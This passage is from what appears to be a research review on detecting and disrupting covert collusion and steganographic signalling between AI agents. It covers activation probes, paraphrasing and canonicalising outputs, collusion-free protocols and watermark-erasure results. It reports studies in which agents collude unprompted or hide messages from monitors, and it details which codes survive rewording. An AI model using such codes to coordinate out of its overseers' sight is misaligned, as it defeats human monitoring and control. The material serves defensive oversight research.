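Nakamura and colleagues describe the first row as evidence that models collude unprompted, mostly in ways that aren't visible in the messages. The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the private channel had made no difference, about half of the models would still have been above zero by chance, and 11 or more would have been above zero about one time in three. A count of 15 or more would have occurred only about one time in 100.

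What the agents wrote often didn't match what they did. Some planned to collude and then didn't, and across models the pair's advantage had only a weak, slightly negative correlation with the collusion rating. Measuring both words and actions is therefore more informative than measuring either alone. But an observer can't tell from an advantage how the agents coordinated, and here they could write to each other in plain words. The observer must also know every agent's possible rewards and which agents to suspect, which would rarely be the case outside a test.

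### Looking inside the models

A company that runs the agents itself may be able to inspect their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to recognise collusion from activations. In the training examples, which came from their benchmark NARCBench, four agents sat on a committee and two of them secretly tried to steer its vote.

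The researchers then applied the probes to a blackjack game without retraining them. One player counted cards and hid the count in ordinary table talk, and a partner used it to decide how much to bet. The pair invented a new code for each of 20 rounds. On each of four models, the best way of combining the agents' scores had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the committee task, read the conversations and caught 11 of the 20 pairs.

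These scores are impressive for codes the probes were not trained on. But the best way of combining scores varied, and an observer would have to choose one in advance. The test also had only 20 innocent runs, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 14 per cent. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion had emerged without instructions. In one of these settings, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes, so a better detector would be especially useful there.

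Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more basic problem with NARCBench. A probe could do well just by detecting an instruction to collude, because every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The NARCBench probe did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

Including refusers in the training data seemed to solve this. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the new probe caught 86 per cent of attempts before the committee voted, and at 0.1 per cent it caught 70 per cent. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input, the AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59 per cent of the runs in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

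The blackjack result may have the same weakness. The card counter and the partner had instructions to collude and had agreed on their code in private, so a probe could have identified them without detecting the signal.

A high detection score can also mislead if the detector only works after the fact. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 once the committee had voted, but it had nothing to check before then. Reading the discussion would not have helped much either, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for that option.

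Mohsin and Rahman did find signs of the decision to collude itself. They gave a group of agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. Even without the instruction in view, the probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. It detected colluding groups with an AUROC of 0.91, but caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Among the 100,000 runs in the first example, it would flag 45 with a signal and 999 without one.

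### When shared context looks like a signal

Each detection method could flag innocent behavior as a hidden signal. For example, two agents that have worked together often understand each other better than a stranger would. One might write "same fix as Tuesday", which would help only a partner with notes from Tuesday. The message would produce a steganographic gap, although neither agent was trying to hide anything.

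| Method | What the observer needs | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human games | Records of human play | An honest program that plays too well |
| Test across companies | Messages, tool calls, timing and known innocent runs | Copies of one model reacting alike to the same news |
| Steganographic gap | The message, the receiver, a sentinel and a suitable task | Notes that only the receiver has |
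| Partner–outsider test | Logged prompts and a way to replay them | A private abbreviation |
| Pair's advantage | All actions and rewards, and a suspected pair | Two agents that divide their work well |
| Activation probes | Access to the models' activations | An agent that refused an instruction to collude |

Denamganaï proposes comparing a partner's reactions with those of several outsiders to find out where a pair's understanding comes from. One outsider would receive a summary of the pair's past exchanges. If it then reacted as the partner did, the pair's shared history would explain the difference. Another outsider would be a different model with the same public history. If the difference grew with this outsider, the pair were probably relying on a habit of the model they share. A difference that stayed the same with every outsider would point to a private channel. The shared history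 could itself contain a harmless abbreviation or a code, so somebody would still have to read it and find out what the pair had used it for.

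## Does rewording or standardising outputs remove the signal?

Even if Willy, the observer, can't tell whether an action carries a signal, he can still interfere with it. He can add noise, paraphrase a message by changing its wording but keeping its meaning, or canonicalise it by replacing all equivalent versions with one standard version. If he does this to every output, he needs no detector, so he can destroy even signals that leave an agent's behaviour statistically unchanged.

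### Three meanings with eight phrasings each

Suppose a software-repair agent says which file it will open next, and the parser, the tests and the settings are all reasonable choices. The agent can write "I'll" or "I will", "open" or "read", and "next" or "now", which gives eight phrasings for each file and 24 possible messages. If it uses them all equally often, each message carries log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits.

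Willy could replace every message with a fixed form, such as "Next file: tests". That leaves three possible messages, which carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The missing 3 bits are log₂ 8, the amount that the phrasing could carry. Other kinds of interference remove different amounts:

| What Willy does to the phrasing | Most bits left in the phrasing | Most bits left in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4.58 |
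| Picks a new one at random, one time in ten | 2.33 | 3.91 |
| Picks a new one at random, half the time | 0.78 | 2.37 |
| Rewrites everything except "I'll" or "I will" | 1 | 2.58 |
| Picks a new one at random, every time | 0 | 1.58 |
| Uses the fixed form | 0 | 1.58 |

Error correction can recover a signal that rewording corrupts only occasionally. A careless paraphraser may change nearly every word and still preserve one bit, so the amount of visible rewriting is a poor guide to how much information it removes. Random rewording removes the signal as well as a fixed form does only if the new phrasing doesn't depend on the old one at all.

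The choice of file could still carry 79 bits over 50 such messages, unless the task leaves only one sensible file to open. Preset bid increments likewise left companies free to choose a licence. Willy could choose the file himself, but then he would be doing part of the agent's job. Randomly changing choices that matter also harms the task. In Chang and Echizen's mazes, random moves lengthened the routes long before they destroyed the message. Denoising between CycleGAN's generators was easier because the pictures didn't need the faint detail it removed.

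Sorting a list of five files alphabetically removes the 6.9 bits that their order could carry, but if the agent picked the five from 20 candidates, its selection can still carry 13.9 bits. Sorting also loses useful information if the agent had put the most likely culprit first.

### A rule that leaves one move

In a board game, Willy can require players to choose the lowest-numbered of the best moves. When X opens a game of tic-tac-toe in the centre, O can safely reply in any of the four corners, so the choice could carry 2 bits. Under the rule, O has to take the top-left corner, so the move carries no signal. Anyone can check that players follow the rule, because the game is small enough for everyone to agree on which moves keep the draw.

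Chess players have to rely on engines, and engines differ. Suppose three honest players follow the rule in the same position, each with a different engine. These invented scores are in centipawns:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engine | 30 | 30 | 28 | 12 | 1 |
| Second engine | 27 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Third engine | 27 | 28 | 30 | 12 | 3 |

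If Willy uses the second engine and insists on its answer, he will accuse two honest players. If he accepts any move within 3 centipawns of the best, Alice again has three moves to choose from. Her choice can carry 1.58 bits, and she can blame her engine for it. Rounding the scores to the nearest ten doesn't prevent disagreements, because scores as close as 24 and 26 round to 20 and 30.

Willy could make everyone run the same engine in the same repeatable way. That rule would determine every move, but then he could run the engine himself and wouldn't need the players.

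Such rules suit choices that hardly matter. The agent that repaired a date parser could send at most 5.58 bits through its seven calls. If it had to read files in alphabetical order and take variable names from a fixed list, it could send only 1 bit, by choosing whether to search the text or list the folder. However, it might then have to read two irrelevant files before the one named in the error message.

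### Resetting unused fields

Computer networks send data in small blocks called packets, each with a header that tells the network how to handle it. Some header bits have no function in most packets, so a sender can hide a message in them without affecting delivery. A traffic normaliser is a device on the route that sets these bits to standard values. If it clears three unused bits in every packet, it removes up to 3,000 bits of hidden message from a thousand packets, and the packets still work as before.

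Other fields are harder to standardise because the network uses them. One limits how many more times the network can forward a packet, which stops misdirected packets from circulating for ever. A sender could encode data in the starting value, but a normaliser that kept resetting it could remove this protection. A sender can also encode data in the gaps between packets, and a normaliser can even those out only by delaying packets, which slows the connection.

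In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) trace the use of normalisers against hidden signals to work published in 2002. Later designs change their rules over time, so that people sending hidden signals can't easily work out which fields will get through. Another design sets its rules based on the traffic it observes, and its developers reported better results than with periodic changes.

### One acceptable message for each action

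Cryptographers have applied this idea much more strictly to card games. Players who don't trust anyone to deal can play over a network by exchanging encrypted messages and proofs that they are following the rules. But secure encryption needs random numbers, and two cheats can use those numbers to hide information about their cards, which the other players may be unable to detect. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) proved that the other players can still prevent this.

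The protocol has two stages:

1. Before the deal, the players generate all the random numbers and keys they will need. Cheats can pass hidden messages at this point, but they have no cards to tell each other about.
2. During play, nothing is random. For each action that a player might choose, the others will accept exactly one message, including the proof that comes with it. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

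The proofs keep a player's cards private only from people who don't know that player's secret key, so a cheat who had told an accomplice the key in advance could reveal cards through a correct proof. To prevent this, each key depends partly on random strings from the other players, who deliver them in sealed envelopes at the end of the first stage. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone opens one, so a cheat can't read a string and pass it to the accomplice. If at least one player is honest, the accomplice can't work out the key.

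Lepinski and colleagues proved that this works for any finite game in which everybody sees every action, assuming a standard kind of cryptographic function exists. They also showed that it can fail without the envelopes, in games with no fixed end, or when actions are private. Ordinary poker qualifies because everyone can see which of the five cards each player replaces. If the others learn only how many cards a player replaced, no collusion-free protocol exists.

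Even in ordinary poker, players can still signal through the game's own choices. There are 32 ways to choose which cards to replace, so that decision can carry up to 5 bits if the players agree on a code beforehand. They can also wink, cough or vary the timing of their messages. They lose the extra room for signalling that the cryptography would have given them.

### Rewording a model's reasoning

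Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so an observer who wants to standardise ordinary language has to use another model to reword it. Researchers first used rewording to test whether a model's written reasoning contained a code.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a large language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question. A model that hadn't seen the question then reworded only the beginning of each sample, because the last few sentences usually stated the answer. The original model continued from the reworded text and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which suggests that the exact wording hadn't been helping the model.

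The rewording test was better evidence on some tasks than on others. Reasoning raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28 to 43 per cent, so if a hidden code had contributed to that gain, rewording could have measurably lowered accuracy. On easy science questions, accuracy was 96 per cent with or without reasoning, so rewording could have revealed little. The model also wrote the rest of its reasoning after the reworded part, so it could have restarted a code there.

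In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) first showed that a code could improve a model's performance. They trained GPT-3.5 on political questions in which the user's biography contained an indirect clue to the user's views. To follow the clue, the model had to work out the year of an election. Models that answered immediately matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time. Models trained to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year, did so 80 per cent of the time. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no such benefit.

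They then measured how much hidden information could survive rewording. Programs hid messages in models' answers to everyday requests and algebra problems, with methods ranging from the choice of opening sentence to invented acronyms. GPT-3.5 reworded the answers, and in one version it also saw the question and kept only what was needed to answer it. A decoder tried to recover the message. After rewording, nearly every method carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters.

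That average can conceal an occasional success. For a message of *n* bits that arrives intact with frequency *f*, they estimated the capacity as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)].

A 30-bit message that gets through one time in 15 counts as about 1.6 bits, even though one complete message might be all that Alice needs. The formula also counts every damaged message as worthless, even if some of its bits survived.

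More recent codes have survived rewording better. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 hid one of eight colours in each sentence of a text. Rewording reduced the share of colours decoded correctly from 95.7 to 54.8 per cent, where guessing would give 12.5. The estimated capacity fell from about 39 to 14 bits per thousand characters. The lower figure is still nearly five times what Roger and Greenblatt found, though the two tests used different texts, codes and models.

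Agents can also adapt their codes to rewording, as Mathew and colleagues found in training. Dineen and colleagues report that rewording cut message recovery in an established code from 98.8 to 45 per cent, but that agents whose messages were reworded from the start still learned to communicate.

### Training on reworded reasoning

In 2025 Roger, by then at Anthropic, used rewording to test whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to rely on a code. A second model paraphrased 10,000 correct maths solutions written by the trained model, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then took two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained one on the original solutions and the other on the paraphrases. The two copies did almost equally well on new problems.

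According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic later used this method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. They argue that either result is hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code, a code may have survived the paraphrasing, or both copies may have failed to learn to use it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed either a code or ordinary steps of reasoning.

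The researchers adapted their loan-application experiment to find out what paraphrasing removes. This time the model learned to hide in each summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which again determined the right decision. Someone who knew only the applicant's finances could be right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers tried six codes and two paraphrasing instructions: a mild one adapted from Roger's and a stronger one that told the paraphraser to disrupt any hidden signal. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions over 1,000 summaries per code, averaged over three training runs.

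| What carried the signal | Original | Mild rewording | Strong rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Neutral tone or invented risks | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

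Mild rewording removed only one of the six codes. Neither version had much effect on the last two, whose signal was in the meaning, because a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves the signal. The 38 per cent accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, since it is worse than guessing and a receiver who reversed every decision would be right 62 per cent of the time.

The researchers planted these codes, and codes that emerge in training may be less robust. But the results show that equal performance after paraphrasing doesn't prove that there is no code. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also planted a code of their own and showed that the test could find it. Even then, the test would rule out only codes that the paraphraser can remove.

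Rewording can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser on their coin-flip reasoning. They rewarded it for making the text as useful to a reader without the code words as to the model that had them, while keeping that model's answer the same. After this training, the paraphrased text was almost equally useful to both.

### Why enough edits erase a watermark

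The owner of a watermark wants it to survive rewording. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without seriously reducing the quality of the output.

According to one argument, someone can probably remove a watermark by repeatedly making small random edits and keeping each one that leaves the text good enough. After many edits, the text is close to a random pick from all the acceptable answers, wherever it started. A detector with few false alarms can't flag most acceptable answers, so it probably won't flag the final text. The person editing doesn't need to know the key or how the watermark works.

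In the message about the next file, each edit picks one of the three wording choices at random and sets it by a coin toss. After ten edits, the chance that a particular choice is still untouched is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. After 20 edits, it is 0.03 per cent.

The proof needs two main assumptions. First, the editor must be able to tell whether an edited output is still good enough. Second, random edits must preserve quality often enough, and connect the acceptable outputs well enough, for the editor to reach almost any of them in a practical number of steps. The argument doesn't apply if a question has one exact answer, or if moving between two good answers means passing through many bad ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. They also removed three existing text watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

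The theorem is of limited use to Willy because it covers edits that preserve quality, not necessarily meaning. Someone who wants an unmarked essay may accept a different essay that is just as good, but Willy usually wants the same report that the agent wrote. If his edits can change "tests" to "settings" because either would be a sensible next step, they will eventually erase the signal in the choice of file, but the announcement will no longer match what the agent does.

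### What rewording costs

Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 of their summaries with the paraphrases. Mild rewording preserved the facts in 97 per cent of cases and strong rewording in 84 per cent. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Such errors changed decisions even when the summaries contained no hidden code. After strong rewording, accuracy on applications that should have been rejected fell from 67 to 59 per cent, apparently because the vaguer text left out signs of financial trouble.

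Roger and Greenblatt found that rewording did little harm to performance on algebra problems, but on everyday requests a judge preferred the answers to a reference answer 8 per cent less often after rewording. They also expected rewording to harm poetry and other writing in which the exact words matter. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 reword GPT-4's output added 5 per cent to the cost and 50 per cent to the waiting time.

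Willy could save money and avoid some errors by rewording only suspicious outputs, but he would then depend on a detector again. Dimgba and Williams hid messages in 104 answers by choosing between synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 messages. When they rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector, with its threshold set to limit false alarms, they stopped one message. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 answers that had no hidden message. These counts favour the defence, because a message counts as stopped if even one bit is wrong.

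### What nobody can safely reword

A paraphraser cannot produce substitutes for some outputs. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for use in encryption. A paraphraser might flag the number as a possible hidden message but be unable to generate another suitable prime. It may also flag an agent's choice of example as suspicious but be unable to produce a better one. Rewording program code is risky because swapping two function calls may break the program, and checking whether it does can require a thorough understanding of the rest of the code.

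Roger and Greenblatt suggest restricting such choices before the agent makes them. An evaluator could penalise an agent for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library, or an example other than the standard one. Coding rules could fix the order of function calls when the order makes no difference. These restrictions also prevent the agent from using a better but unusual example.

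Willy can replace a proposed tool call with an equivalent one only before it runs. Once the agent has sent a payment, deleted a file or made a move against an opponent, rewriting the transcript can hide the choice from later readers, but anyone who saw the action has already received the signal. The rewritten transcript would also misreport what the agent did.
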